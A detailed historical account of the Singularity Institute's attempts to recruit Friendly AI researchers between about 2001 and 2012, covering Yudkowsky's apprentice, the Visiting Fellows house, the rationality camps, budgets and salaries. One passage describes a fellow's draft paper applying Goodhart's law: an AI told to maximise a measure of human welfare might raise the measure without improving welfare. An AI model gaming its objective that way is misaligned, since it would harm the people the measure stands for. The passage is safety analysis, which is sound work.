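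Adrian Tymes had raised a related objection with Yudkowsky on another mailing list in April 2001. Arctic Fox (2001), in *Making HAL Your Pal*, quotes Tymes as saying that he had built complex systems himself. In his experience, publishing everything was a "practical prerequisite", including notes detailed enough for another person to build the system. Arctic Fox, who signed the message "Paul", directed Tymes to SL4, where members had recently been discussing an open-source seed AI.

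The institute had already given up its open-source plan, and its secrecy made recruiting harder. According to Wikipedia, *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* was still the most detailed public version of the institute's AI theory in late 2005. Emerson had told candidates that the real framework was far more advanced. Gifted outsiders could not examine that framework, so they could not show that they belonged on the team by improving it or finding a flaw in it. They could comment on the older paper or ask to join without having seen the newer work.

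### How Yudkowsky chose Marcello Herreshoff

Yudkowsky described the early recruitment of Marcello Herreshoff in his 2007 essay *Say Not "Complexity"*. Herreshoff had competed nationally in mathematical and computing olympiads, which led Yudkowsky to take a closer look. To find out whether Herreshoff could learn to think about AI, Yudkowsky gave him a problem to talk through.

Yudkowsky asked how an AI might discover for itself how to solve a Rubik's Cube. Programming a solution in advance is trivial, but this AI would have to work out how the cube behaves and then invent the idea of a macro, a sequence of turns that can be used as a single step. Herreshoff began to answer that the AI would need "complexity" to do one thing and complexity to do another. Yudkowsky told him not to use the word, and Herreshoff objected that some amount of complexity must be enough.

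Yudkowsky asked whether Herreshoff had read his January 2005 essay, *A Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation*, and Herreshoff said he had. Yudkowsky then told him that "complexity" did not concentrate his probability mass, meaning that a real explanation makes some outcomes more likely than others, while "complexity" would have fitted anything the AI did. Herreshoff saw the point at once, compared the word to "emergence", and said he now had to think about how the step might actually happen. Yudkowsky thought, "Maybe this one is teachable."

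The competitions had only led to Herreshoff's conversation with Yudkowsky, who used it to see whether Herreshoff would notice that he had skipped over the hard part and go back to it. Yudkowsky believed that nearly everyone makes this mistake, and that people discussing AGI make it constantly. This was a sensible thing to test, but he had to test candidates himself, one at a time, and rely on his own judgement.

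Yudkowsky took Herreshoff on as an "apprentice", and they worked together on AI theory for a year. They often met things they did not understand, and each time they said "magic", as in "X magically does Y", to mark a gap they would have to fill later. According to a later comment on Less Wrong, their research included an attempt to express Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal for the goals of a Friendly AI mathematically. Under that proposal, an AI would infer people's true preferences from their behavior.

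Yudkowsky's work with Herreshoff also supports Corwin's point about error. In the 2011 interview in which he admitted feeling inadequate at mathematics, Yudkowsky said that Herreshoff had once proved in thirty seconds a result that he had failed to prove in an hour. Sometimes Herreshoff would race through a long derivation and Yudkowsky would look at the answer and say it was wrong, and Yudkowsky was right perhaps half the time. By then Herreshoff was studying at Stanford and working with him in the summers, so even recruiting Herreshoff successfully had not given Yudkowsky a permanent full-time colleague.

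### A research community as well as a team

The institute broadened its formal purpose in 2007. According to the Timelines chronology, it told the tax authorities that it would foster a research community as well as develop safe AGI that could modify itself. An institute announcement quoted in *SIAI's Short-Term Research Program*, a forum post, explained that there was not yet a field studying safe self-improving systems, so the institute had to "boot-strap" one into existence. It would make some progress itself and use the results to interest other AI researchers.

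Recruiting professors was a different problem, because a professor could contribute to the field without having to leave a university, meet Yudkowsky's standard or even agree with his plan to build the AI. But the institute would have to publish good work first, and it had very few people to do that work.

That year it also appointed Ben Goertzel, an established AGI researcher, as director of research. According to the chronology, his work there was limited to OpenCog, an open-source AGI project that began in 2008 with a grant from the institute and code from the company Novamente. His appointment did not add anyone to the small private group working on Friendliness theory.

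### Essays as a way of finding colleagues

Yudkowsky had meanwhile returned to his 2003 idea of attracting programmers by writing about rationality. Robin Hanson started the blog Overcoming Bias in November 2006, where Yudkowsky went on to post essays almost daily on common errors in reasoning, how to avoid them, and what they meant for AI. He used these essays as the starting material for Less Wrong in February 2009 and finished the main series, known as the Sequences, that April.

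Such writing could prepare recruits before Yudkowsky met them. Herreshoff had read the essay on explanation before his interview, so Yudkowsky could correct him in one sentence instead of spending an afternoon on the underlying theory. Someone who had read hundreds of essays would have learned much more of what Yudkowsky wanted a colleague to know.

Yudkowsky stated this purpose before and during the writing. In the 2003 message, he linked the planned book directly to the search for programmers, though it is only a presumption in the chronology that this book became the Sequences. In September 2008, well into the series, he told his readers he hoped one of them was more gifted than he was.

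He gave a broader reason in *Rationality: Common Interest of Many Causes*, an essay for Less Wrong. After "years of bogging down", he wrote, he had "explicitly recursed on the job of creating rationalists". In programming, a procedure recurses when it sets aside its main task to do a smaller one that the main task depends on. Here the smaller task was to produce people who could reason well enough to see why the institute's work mattered. The essay is as much about supporters, and even sympathetic bystanders, as it is about researchers.

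In the 2011 interview, he also recalled spending a few years "beating my head against the wall" trying to get other people involved, then going back to explain the basics. One of these was scope insensitivity, people's tendency to care hardly more about a large number of victims than a small one. He thought that an audience unfamiliar with such ideas would always prefer a more appealing charity to AI research. He said the institute had grown faster and attracted more interesting people since he began, but gave no figures.

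Thousands of people could learn about scope insensitivity and become donors, but the Friendly AI team needed a few people who could invent new mathematics. A popular series of essays could reach both groups, since a larger audience probably contained more exceptional people, but its popularity was not evidence that the institute had found them.

The essays also took up the time of the institute's main researcher. Replying to a question on Less Wrong, *How are you going to address the perceived and actual lack of rigor*, Carl Shulman wrote that Yudkowsky had done a disproportionate share of the research on Friendly AI, with Herreshoff contributing less. He said Yudkowsky had been heavily occupied for several years with the two blogs and his book, partly to recruit. Shulman worked at the institute and was defending it, so he had no reason to exaggerate how much time the writing took. That time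 was well spent if the essays brought in several researchers as good as Herreshoff, but if they brought in mostly readers and donors, the research lost years of its most productive worker's time.

Two years after Less Wrong opened, the institute had still not formed its Friendly AI team. According to notes of a February 2011 conversation between institute staff and the charity evaluator GiveWell (Open Philanthropy, 2011), Yudkowsky was turning the Sequences into two books. He also planned to attend that year's AGI conference, where he hoped to make the connections he would need to build a Friendly AI team "down the line". Peter de Blanc, by then a research fellow, was trying to get a paper or two accepted at the conference.

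By then, Less Wrong had replaced the SL4 mailing list as the institute's main place to find people. On a 2009 page about its accomplishments, the institute called the forum "a key venue for SIAI recruitment" and said that many of its Visiting Fellows had first discovered the institute there. That December, *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows* (Salamon, 2009) invited more people to join them. It appeared on Less Wrong, and Thomas McCabe copied it to SL4.

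## The summer interns and Visiting Fellows, 2008 to 2011

Before that call, the institute had already brought volunteers together for two summers, starting with an intern program in 2008. In the summer of 2009, according to Salamon, 15 Less Wrong readers shared a big house in Santa Clara, California, with whiteboards and a set of projects for reducing existential risk, the danger that humanity dies out or permanently ruins its future. From then on, the institute hosted volunteers year-round as Visiting Fellows, housing and feeding them for stays of one week to three months.

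Little is recorded about the 2008 interns. Two of them commented on the program at the end of 2009. One said it had been fun and very educational, and that he or she was still using ideas tried out on the other participants. The other agreed with Salamon that being there felt like learning to think. Neither said what the group had worked on. Both had gone back in 2009, so they were probably among the more satisfied interns.

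### Three calls for volunteers

The institute advertised for these volunteers on Less Wrong three times in little more than a year. The first call, *SIAI call for skilled volunteers and potential interns*, appeared in spring 2009, while the new forum temporarily banned discussion of AI. The institute made an exception because students would soon be settling their summer plans. A summer project was not yet certain, and the institute was "seeing who's out there", but it later added to the post that a project now looked likely.

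Applicants needed only one strength from a long list that began with "dazzling brilliance at math or philosophy" and also included academic publishing, wide scientific knowledge, social skills, marketing, reliability with mundane tasks, running large events, and writing software other than AI. The only firm requirements were to be capable, rational and interested in reducing existential risk. The institute promised special consideration to promising young people but said it was mostly looking for older people with "actual past success", although by 2012 it openly preferred younger applicants.

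One reader, who had once tried to volunteer for Yudkowsky, asked what had changed and whether there were any new projects. The volunteering had ended badly for outside and personal reasons, and the reader had seen nothing useful from the institute since Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal for the goals of a Friendly AI. The reply was that there would be new projects if a group of interns came together. The institute was recruiting people first and would find work for them afterwards, which makes sense for an organisation that wants to meet talented people but is an odd way to staff a research problem.

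In December 2009 Salamon raised the requirements slightly. Applicants now had to seriously aspire to rationality and be "passionate" about reducing existential risk. Management experience came first on her list of useful traits, and brilliance at mathematics or philosophy had dropped to fourth. She had added a legal background, web design and extraversion to the list. She also wanted people who differed from the typical Less Wrong reader, because they might notice something the institute had missed.

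It was fourth again in the last of the three calls, *Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute* (2010), which Salamon posted that May. The call listed people with start-up experience who could walk into an unstructured place and create useful projects for themselves and others, followed by people skilled at building communities. Salamon may not have meant the order as a ranking, but the additions all describe people who could run things and get on with others.

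The May call mentioned "a tendency to win math competitions", the closest any of the three calls came to the olympiad standard that Yudkowsky had restated for his own team the previous December. A reader who had taught high-school math questioned this criterion, having found that students who were good at competitions and little else often attempted only problems they were confident of solving and struggled with unfamiliar kinds. That would be a serious weakness in a Friendly AI researcher, but the objection does not apply to competition winners who are also good at other things.

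### Persuading the hesitant

Salamon worked hard to undo the kind of discouragement Yudkowsky had built into his requirements page. In December she reported that more than one brilliant and capable person had held back from contacting the institute for fear of not being "good enough". She told such people to write anyway and "let us be the one to say 'no'". She argued that reading one more application takes only a moment, while missing a good applicant is a serious loss, so attracting many unsuitable people is worthwhile if it brings in one suitable one.

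The argument holds as long as the institute can tell the two apart with little effort or expense. Yudkowsky was looking for much rarer people and had chosen the opposite policy, and both policies were in effect at the same time.

She counted 19 emails within about two days of the December call. In May, readers commented "email sent", and others upvoted them. One reader supposed the votes were meant to encourage people who might otherwise be put off. Another argued that online groups hear far more from people who disagree than from people who agree, and that rewarding applicants helped correct for this. The enthusiasm was real, but an email took only a few minutes to write and didn't commit the sender to anything.

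The institute paid for room and board and, where necessary, airfare, but Salamon offered "no other stipend". One reader replied that a month off work without a salary would be difficult to manage. A software developer from Sweden used five weeks of holiday to stay at the house in 2009. The terms suited students and people between jobs much better than the older, successful people the institute had said it mostly wanted in spring 2009, who were likely to have jobs to leave and homes to keep paying for.

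### How the institute chose

Applicants wrote to Salamon explaining why they were interested and what skills they had, with some evidence of those skills. They could attach a résumé and propose projects. In spring 2009 she did the first screening alone, and the institute decided through further correspondence whether it wanted to know more. By May 2010 she asked only for a résumé and a few sentences. None of the calls for applicants mentioned a test or a sample problem like the Rubik's Cube question Yudkowsky had asked Herreshoff.

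The process also let Salamon collect contacts. She asked people to write even if they could come only later or wanted to help in another way. When an 18-year-old who had left high school commented on the December call to ask which skills to develop, she urged everyone serious about existential risk to email her, because people seemed to choose better paths when they discussed their plans with others.

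The institute had asked timid people to apply and let it say no, but it did not always tell applicants its decision promptly. In April 2011 one applicant complained in the comments on *Mini-camp on Rationality, Awesomeness, and Existential Risk* (2011) of having applied for the fellowship, heard nothing, and learned only after several months and some pestering that the institute did not need them at the time. Others voted the complaint up. Salamon apologised for not having told fellowship applicants when she knew the answer, and promised to do so in future. The institute should have been especially careful to reply, since timid applicants were the most likely to take silence as confirmation that they should never have written.

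### Life in the Santa Clara house

*Travel diary, days 38-47*, from the public diary Kaj Sotala kept as xuenay, gives the fullest account of the house. Sotala arrived in early April 2010 and interviewed Mike Blume, a fellow who had been there since the previous summer. Blume had studied for a doctorate in experimental particle physics at Santa Barbara. He had found Yudkowsky's essays through links on Reddit, given up Christianity partly because of them, and become one of the more highly rated writers on Less Wrong.

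Salamon recruited Blume in person. She and Steve Rayhawk, a colleague at the institute, were passing through Santa Barbara, and she proposed a meeting of local Less Wrong readers. The next day she told Blume that, with billions of lives at stake, even a one in a thousand chance of changing the outcome was worth as much as saving millions of lives for certain. He asked his department for a leave of absence, moved to Santa Clara for the summer, and never went back to his doctorate.

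Fellows shared the cooking, the shopping and the mess. Blume enjoyed being able to feed ten people from one pot, and said interesting conversations went on at all hours. When he arrived, the house's only car had a manual gearbox and only Salamon could drive it, so at 24 he learned to drive and got his licence. He thought living in a group had made him stronger by pushing him to take on responsibilities he had avoided.

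The work had little structure. Sotala wrote that people were basically free to do whatever they wanted, and that he and some others had found this difficult at first, though he had come to prefer it. A points system introduced in spring 2010 gave fellows some idea of which projects would be most valuable, but they still picked their own. This freedom explains why Salamon began her May call by asking for people who could invent their own work. It also meant that a gifted newcomer with no project in mind could easily spend a short visit reading and talking.

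Some visitors did little else and were happy with it. A fellow who stayed two weeks compared the visit to a Less Wrong meetup that never stopped. Its main public results were a forum post and a wiki entry, and people there considered writing for Less Wrong a good use of time. The fellow also did rationality exercises, learned more about AI risk, and met several of the forum's best-known members.

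Yudkowsky was mostly absent. The same visitor wrote that Yudkowsky was not involved in the program and probably didn't know about the visit. He came to the house one Monday during Sotala's stay to get help with his book on rationality. He missed the constant feedback he had received as a blogger and hoped that company would make him write faster. It did, and he asked Sotala to come and sit with him on several other days. On one of them he broke his record for words written in a day.

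That arrangement helped the book. But if the institute had meant the house to supply the Friendly AI team, one would expect Yudkowsky, who was choosing the team, to know who was staying there. He had said that candidates for the team should write to him and not to Salamon, so recruitment for the house and for the team may have been separate. In that case, a fellow with an unusual gift for the theory could have come and gone without Yudkowsky, the only person looking for that gift, finding out.

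### What the fellows produced

The institute's most complete project from these years was The Uncertain Future, a website where visitors entered their own probabilities for events that might lead to advanced AI or prevent it, and the software calculated what those beliefs implied. Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues presented it at a conference on computing and philosophy in Spain, in *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism* (2009). They wanted to replace storytelling about the future with probability models that could include many uncertain quantities and give proper weight to extreme outcomes.

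The paper lists two of its five authors, Thomas McCabe and Rolf Nelson, as Visiting Fellows. The conference was on 2 to 4 July 2009, only weeks after the rolling program began, so the authors must have done much of the work before the summer group had settled in. The affiliations also come from a version that the institute reissued under its later name. The Swedish developer, who also helped with papers by Carl Shulman and Nick Tarleton, recalled that the fellows of that summer did keep working on the site.

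Other academic work went more slowly. In the summer of 2009, Blume joined Steven Kaas and Andrew Hay on a paper involving economics and mathematical modelling. He learned a good deal but concluded that he should not specialise in writing papers, because people like Kaas were much more productive at it.

By spring 2010, *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis* directed applicants to a page of grant proposals as a guide to current projects. The institute had wanted skilled people, including fellows, to make progress on a number of papers. A commenter on Less Wrong later saw "substantial planning fallacy" in the results, meaning that the institute had underestimated how long the work would take. Versions of many papers were eventually written, the commenter said, but after great delays, and one on how to contain a superintelligence was accepted at a conference that was then cancelled.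 The commenter added that the institute had failed badly to deliver the progress reports it had planned.

Fellows spent much of their time keeping a small organisation running. One who spent a month there in 2010 called it a "startup think-tank" and helped with whatever needed doing. The jobs included teaching somebody to program in C, proofreading, helping to write an application to the National Science Foundation, and preparing for the Singularity Summit, the institute's annual public conference. Fellows had worked on the Summit's website the year before.

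During the month's visit, the same fellow also drafted a paper on AI safety that applied Goodhart's law, an idea from economics, to AI. The law holds that an observed relationship tends to break down once someone tries to exploit it. For example, if a central bank notices that unemployment falls when inflation rises, and then pushes inflation up to create jobs, unemployment may stop falling. The fellow argued that an AI faces a version of this problem, especially as it grows more powerful. An AI told to maximise some measurable sign of human welfare might find ways to raise the measure that have nothing to do with welfare. The fellow described the paper as only a rough draft.

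The fellows' work came closest to the Friendly AI team's own problem near the end of this period. In February 2011 Jasen Murray, who by then ran the program, told GiveWell that the current fellows were trying to model Friendliness, according to notes that Open Philanthropy hosts. Murray added in a comment that they had also been working to formalise and revise updateless decision theory. Wei Dai had proposed this theory, which says that an agent should choose the best overall policy for every situation it might face and follow it, instead of choosing afresh each time it learns something. Such a theory might help describe an AI that keeps its goals while rewriting itself.

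Even then the fellows had other interests. Some were thinking about the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why such a large universe shows no sign of other civilisations, and what it implies about humanity's chances of settling other star systems. Others studied ways to increase human intelligence. Murray did not name any finished results from this work.

In the Less Wrong discussion of *GiveWell.org interviews SIAI*, one reader complained that the institute's secrecy left donors with "absolutely no idea" what their money achieved. Another thought it plausible that everything depended on having funds ready for the right people, but said the institute had to say so and show that such people existed. This reader began to sketch the answer Murray should have given, starting with the Visiting Fellows program. Someone speaking for the institute later said that Murray's answers had not represented its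 positions well, so the interview may make the program look vaguer than it was.

### What the fellows said, and what became of them

Nearly everyone who described the program in public praised it. The Swedish developer had worried about not being talented enough, but said afterward that the others were the smartest and most dedicated people they had ever met. Another intern from 2009 had similar doubts but had returned by December as a volunteer, mostly helping with academic papers. A fellow from the same summer wrote in May 2010 that they now really understood what was happening in the field of existential risk, whereas before they had been guessing.

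Most of these testimonials appeared in the comments on the institute's calls for applicants, where satisfied fellows had every reason to comment but disappointed ones might have thought it unkind to do so. Some of the writers were living in the house at the time or hoped to return. The account by the month-long visitor of 2010 is a partial exception, because it was written for friends rather than applicants. The visitor answered "Yes" when asked whether they had liked it, and named the local sourdough bread as the worst part of the month.

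These accounts are good evidence that people enjoyed the house and learned there. Most of the praise is for the other people there, though, so it is hard to judge the research from these accounts.

The later careers are a better guide to what the program did, though the record covers only a few people and favours those who stayed close to the institute:

| Participant | Part in the program | What came next |
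|---|---|---|
| Mike Blume | Summer 2009 onwards; papers, then technical support | Left his doctorate; by spring 2010 was seeking a software job to support other interns |
| Rolf Nelson | Visiting Fellow; co-author of the 2009 conference paper | Founded a start-up, Honest AI, where Blume interned |
| Thomas McCabe | Visiting Fellow; co-author of the same paper | In the mathematics department at Yale by December 2009 |
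| Louie Helm | At the house in spring 2010, taking over computer support from Blume | Apparently writing the institute's appeals to donors by the end of 2011 |

Blume planned to get a steady job as a programmer, which he reckoned would let him pay for the food and housing of two or three full-time interns. In the meantime he was building the front end of Nelson's site, which collected favourable and unfavourable newspaper reviews of popular science books so that readers could see the best arguments on each side. The two-week visitor similarly planned to succeed in a field they enjoyed and give some of their earnings to reducing existential risk. Neither account shows how much they eventually gave.

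Helm is the clearest example of someone who moved from the program into the institute's work. According to Sotala's diary, he was taking over maintenance of the institute's computers in May 2010. Louie (2011), who is almost certainly the same man, signed the institute's fundraising post at the end of 2011, which listed the year's accomplishments. The program had let the institute try him out before relying on him.

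No one in this small group went on to join the Friendly AI team, because it still did not exist in February 2011. Judged only as a search for Friendly AI researchers, the program did badly. It might have done better if the institute had given fellows a hard piece of the theory to work on, kept the best of them for longer and made sure that Yudkowsky met them. Most visits were too short for difficult mathematics, the chores took up time, and the lack of pay made it hard to stay.

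The people running it would probably not have accepted that test. Blume told Sotala that every strategy he knew for dealing with existential risk involved handing the problem to somebody else. Yudkowsky wanted to hand it to a machine more intelligent than people. The other approach was to create a large, connected group of capable people who would find new solutions, and Blume believed that a main purpose of the fellowships was to start such a group. Vassar compared the house to a university.

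By that standard the results were much better. At the house, online readers came to know and trust one another, and some of them reorganised their lives around the cause. Murray told GiveWell that the program, which cost about $15,000 a month, had "almost paid for itself" through donations. He gave no figures for the donations and had run the program himself, so his claim is weak evidence about its finances. But it does suggest that the institute had come to value its fellows as future supporters at least as much as future researchers.

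### The end of the fellowships and the camps of 2011

The institute gave up the Santa Clara house at the end of November 2010 and planned to move the fellows to a larger, more permanent place in Berkeley. A Less Wrong reader who hoped to visit in January 2011 asked, in *Where in the world is the SIAI house?*, whether the house still existed. One reply said that the program had only temporary arrangements.

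The program lasted a few months longer. Murray told GiveWell in February that the "current incarnation" would end in March and that the next program, a Rationality Boot Camp, would run from June to the middle of August. He announced the camp on Less Wrong in *Rationality Boot Camp*, writing that the institute had learned a lot from more than a year of fellowships, though he did not say what, and was "going to try something different". The delays with the papers and the disruption of the move may have contributed to the change, but no one gave them as the reason.

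Fellows at the house had chosen their own projects, but campers would follow a timetable six days a week, getting up, meditating, cooking, exercising and attending lectures together. Murray planned to teach them focus, courage and how to bet at the right odds. To build courage, they would make requests they knew people would refuse. They would also learn to draw, to notice details they usually missed, and switch games every few days to practise learning. At the end some would go to Burning Man, a festival in the Nevada desert.

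Murray looked for people who had been highly productive or already reasoned well, and interviewed them over Skype. Candidates had to have read at least some of Yudkowsky's Sequences. The plan included no research. As with the fellowships, the institute covered room, board and airfare.

He also promised to compare training methods by giving different exercises to different participants and tracking the results. This was a good idea for a program that wanted to be "evidence-based", but the camp took at most ten people. With five in each group, one unusually able or unhappy participant could change the result, and only a very large effect would have been detectable.

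Readers had other doubts. One calculated that ten weeks at the pace of army basic training came to 660 hours, and wondered how anyone would fill them with mental exercises. This reader suggested a one- or two-week camp, which working people could attend and the organisers could repeat and improve. Another asked whether participants could refuse particular activities. A former fellow who lived nearby and had talked to Murray about the plans defended the hardship, arguing that doing anything difficult involves fear, frustration and disapproval, and that people who can stand those feelings are more likely to finish what they start.

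The camp did take place. One participant started a blog about it and was then its only contributor. *The first four days* (2011), written on Sunday 12 June, describes sessions held that Wednesday, Thursday and Friday. The participant warned that a few days' delay had probably been enough to tidy the memories into a better story, a caution that also applies to most of the testimony from these years.

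The shorter camp that readers wanted took place before the long one. The institute had a free week's rental of the building in Berkeley and used it for a mini-camp from 28 May to 4 June. Salamon taught it with Luke Muehlhauser and Divia Melwani. The plan in *Mini-camp on Rationality, Awesomeness, and Existential Risk* was for sixteen three-hour sessions, with eight on rationality, five on social effectiveness (including body language and fashion), and three on existential risk. The participants also spent an evening thinking up ways to reduce the risk from AI and estimating how much good each would do per dollar.

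Salamon had just over 20 places to fill for a week of classes, and the institute received 112 applications, 91 of them within about four days. The December 2009 call had been followed by 19 emails, but the new form took only ten minutes, and a week is easier to spare than a month.

According to the announcement, the institute was paying because it needed rational, effective people who could train to do the research, fund it, or use their influence in some other way, and because "the old visiting fellows program" had shown that such gatherings could be fruitful. A reader who donated to the institute asked how graduates of the camps would reduce existential risk. Somebody replied that people who benefited would be much more likely to donate for the rest of their lives. Another reader was uneasy about running a program for that purpose.

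One applicant, who was older than most and had no college education, pledged to pay for another participant's flight, then gave the institute $275 and also won a place. Reading about the fellowships and the boot camp had also prompted this donor to go through the institute's tax filings and publish the results as *SIAI—An Examination* (2011).

The institute did not repeat the ten-week format the next year. *Minicamps on Rationality and Awesomeness* announced two three-day camps and one eight-day camp for the summer of 2012, with Yudkowsky now among the instructors. The organisers were also preparing to move the training into a separate nonprofit, which became the Center for Applied Rationality. Participants could still talk to the institute's staff about where to donate, but the announcement described this as entirely optional.

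## Who worked on the research, and what the institute could pay them

The institute housed dozens of people, but from 2004 to 2012 it seems never to have paid more than about six researchers at once. Yudkowsky was the only one who worked on Friendly AI theory throughout, and he often did so part-time. His apprentice, Herreshoff, helped him for a year and after that during summers.

The table combines announcements, tax filings and interviews. It leaves out volunteers and fellows who received only food and housing.

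| Period | Paid to do research | Working on Friendly AI theory |
|---|---|---|
| 2004–2005 | Yudkowsky, through grants; Michael Wilson's pay, if any, is unknown | Yudkowsky; Wilson's part is unclear |
| 2006 | Yudkowsky, now on a salary | Yudkowsky |
| 2007–2008 | Yudkowsky; Ben Goertzel was director of research, pay unknown | Yudkowsky, alongside his blog; Herreshoff at times |
| 2009–2010 | Yudkowsky; probably Anna Salamon, a research fellow by 2009; Goertzel until 2010, pay unknown | Yudkowsky, alongside his writing; Herreshoff at times |
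| February 2011 | Yudkowsky and Salamon on salaries; Peter de Blanc and Steve Rayhawk on stipends | The Visiting Fellows; Yudkowsky was mostly writing books |
| December 2011 | Yudkowsky, Salamon and Carl Shulman; de Blanc and Rayhawk uncertain | Yudkowsky, for some of his time |
| 2012 | Probably much the same people | Yudkowsky, with others at a November workshop |

Staff numbers are hardest to establish for the middle years. In *SIAI vs. FHI achievements, 2008-2010*, Kaj Sotala (2011) counted three salaried people at the institute in both 2008 and 2009, relying on the Less Wrong review of its tax filings. That review concentrated on officers' pay, so the count may miss other staff. One of the three in 2009 was Vassar, the president, so at most two were researchers.

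Not every research post involved Friendly AI theory. In February 2011, Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell took notes on a conversation in which Jasen Murray and others described everyone's work. Salamon and Shulman, who was still a volunteer, were trying to publish the institute's ideas in academia. De Blanc, a Visiting Fellow in 2009, and Rayhawk had been surveying the literature on AGI and were preparing demonstrations for a conference.

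A commenter on the tax review *SIAI—An Examination* described Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's AI work as separate from the institute's other activities. Hiring more people for those other activities did little to speed up the AI work.

### Ben Goertzel and OpenCog

Goertzel worked only on OpenCog, although his title suggests that he directed the research on Friendly AI. According to the Timelines chronology, he had 11 interns on the project in the summer of 2008, whom Google paid through a program for students who write open-source software. Sotala noted that Goertzel also organised the AGI conferences of 2008 and 2009. For a time, then, the institute had more programmers working on general AI than people working on making AI safe.

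The appointment puzzled some supporters. In January 2005 Yudkowsky had written that if Novamente, Goertzel's AGI project, ever succeeded, everybody would die. When a Less Wrong reader later asked how the two had settled their differences, Yudkowsky replied that he and Goertzel were "both convinced the other is mostly harmless". He added that he was confident of this only because he believed Goertzel would not succeed. Someone writing for the institute had reported that "nothing much changes" when it took steps that critics said would make it more credible, and had listed the appointment as one of several such steps.

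Goertzel stepped down in 2010, which did not reduce the number of people working on Friendly AI. The Timelines chronology connects his leaving with Tyler Emerson's departure as executive director in early 2009 and the institute's declining interest in OpenCog. The chronology is a secondary source, but its account is consistent with Sotala's statement that the institute was no longer pursuing general AGI research by September 2011.

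### From a subsistence salary to half a million dollars a year

In May 2004 the institute was struggling to pay even one researcher. Emerson was looking for major donors who would together match up to $10,000 in gifts from other supporters, which could raise $20,000 towards what he called a subsistence salary for Yudkowsky. Jason Joachim had pledged $2,000 of the matching money. Once Emerson had the rest, the other supporters would have 90 days to give their half.

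His list of donations for March and April shows why he needed the appeal. Edwin Evans gave $7,000, Mikko Rauhala gave $1,200, and two others gave $200 each. Five people had pledged between $10 and $150 a month, for a total of $280 a month, or $3,360 a year. The two months brought in about $9,000, more than three quarters of it from Evans. *SIAI—An Examination* reports that the institute had roughly $32,450 at the end of 2004. The institute could not have promised a second researcher a steady income, which helps to explain why the call for programmers in the same bulletin asked for volunteers.

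The investor Peter Thiel changed this. Between December 2005 and February 2006 he matched $100,000 of other donations, five times the most Emerson had hoped to raise for Yudkowsky in total. In 2007 Thiel gave $125,000, Robert Zahra $123,000 and Brian Cartmell $75,000. The institute's income reached $426,000 in 2008, by Sotala's figures, and about $630,000 in 2009.

The institute also lost $118,803 to theft in 2009. It reported that a contractor stole the money, though the Timelines chronology also mentions two former employees. Amy Willey, then an intern, discovered the theft in November. The institute made her its chief compliance officer the next month and chief operating officer in April 2010. The stolen money would have paid a researcher Salamon's salary for more than three years.

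By February 2011 the institute was spending about $500,000 a year. It told Karnofsky that it had received between $500,000 and $700,000 over the previous year, $250,000 of it from Thiel. The parties agreed to leave these figures as rough estimates. The four full-time salaries were:

| Employee | Main work | Yearly salary |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Research fellow, writing two books | $80,000 |
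| Vassar | President | $60,000 |
| Willey | Chief operating officer | $50,000 |
| Salamon | Academic outreach | $36,000 |

De Blanc, Rayhawk and Murray received room and board plus $1,500 a month. The notes are inconsistent about whether the other fellows also received the stipend. The fellows program, which brought new people in for short visits, cost $15,000 a month, or $180,000 over a full year. That was more than the combined $116,000 in salaries for Yudkowsky and Salamon, the institute's two salaried researchers.

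### What the same people could earn elsewhere

Yudkowsky's pay was modest for a programmer but no longer subsistence. His salary rose by a fifth in 2008. The filings show $95,000 for 2009, which he said included a month of his 2010 salary that a payroll company had paid early by mistake. Spread over thirteen months, that comes to about $88,000 a year, a little more than the figure in GiveWell's notes. *SIAI—An Examination* suggested that he could earn a fair amount more as a software developer in industry. One reader's programmer friends had warned against taking any job in San Francisco for less than $90,000, because it would feel like subsistence.

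Salamon earned well under half of that, and the fellows on stipends received $18,000 a year plus room and board. The Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research group that also studied risks from AI, is a closer comparison than a software company. Commenting on Sotala's post, David Althaus said the Oxford group's budget seemed to give research fellows around £45,000, or about $69,000 at the exchange rate used in that discussion, though he wondered whether he had misread the tables. Shulman put the full cost of an Oxford researcher at about $200,000 for two years, including benefits, office space and travel.

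Readers argued about this kind of gap when the institute advertised, probably in late 2011, for someone to develop a rationality curriculum at $36,000 a year. The job involved teaching and design rather than research, so it is only indirect evidence about researchers' pay. But $36,000 was the institute's standard salary, and Salamon said that she, Shulman, Michael Anissimov and Luke Muehlhauser had been willing to work for about that much.

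One reader thought the salary should have been three or four times higher for the skills the advertisement asked for, and said that even schoolteachers generally earned much more. This reader suspected that the institute wanted believers who would sacrifice their earnings, or young people who did not know how much they could earn. Salamon answered that the institute needed help immediately and had no budget for more. She said she was living comfortably on the standard salary and did not want to recruit only idealists. She thought the job might suit people who had no children or wanted to learn a lot in a year.

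A medical graduate who was looking for a hospital post defended the offer, saying it was about 150% of the average American income during a recession with 9% unemployment. The critic replied that full-time workers with a bachelor's degree earned a median of $56,000, and that a doctor could do more for the cause by practising medicine and donating most of the salary. Someone else said that another recent advertisement at similar pay had drawn applicants with doctorates and three years' experience.

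The institute could evidently fill posts at this salary. It was much less likely to attract the "older superstars" on Yudkowsky's list, who had the most to give up and often had families to support. The low pay would have mattered less to a recent graduate, but a graduate could also stay at a university and work on related mathematics without moving to one of the most expensive parts of the United States.

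### Where the time went

When Vassar became president in February 2009, he promised in *Introducing Myself* (2009), a post on the institute's website, to build on the Singularity Summit and increase the institute's research. For a staff of this size, the two aims competed. The Summit, which began in 2006, cost $101,577 in 2007. The institute started charging for admission in 2008. By 2010 the Summit brought in slightly more than it cost, so it no longer used up donations, but it still took up working hours, including those of people with research to write.

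Yudkowsky's time mattered most because nobody could replace him on the theory. He had written about a million words of essays by April 2009. In February 2010 he began publishing *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a serial novel that used Harry Potter to teach readers how to reason. He then started turning the essays into books, and by the end of 2011 he was also helping to set up the separate organisation for rationality training.

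In December 2011, a month after taking charge, Muehlhauser defended this use of Yudkowsky's time in *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*. He argued that people working on a problem that allows no trial run must first overcome ordinary errors of judgement. He also thought the Harry Potter novel had brought in a fifth or a quarter of the money from that summer's matching appeal, which surprised him. Yudkowsky planned to return to AI full-time once the new organisation was running.

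If Muehlhauser's figure is right and the novel paid for part of the research budget, some of Yudkowsky's writing was successful fundraising. But while he was writing, the institute had very little research to fund, and it had not hired anyone who could continue work on the theory without him.

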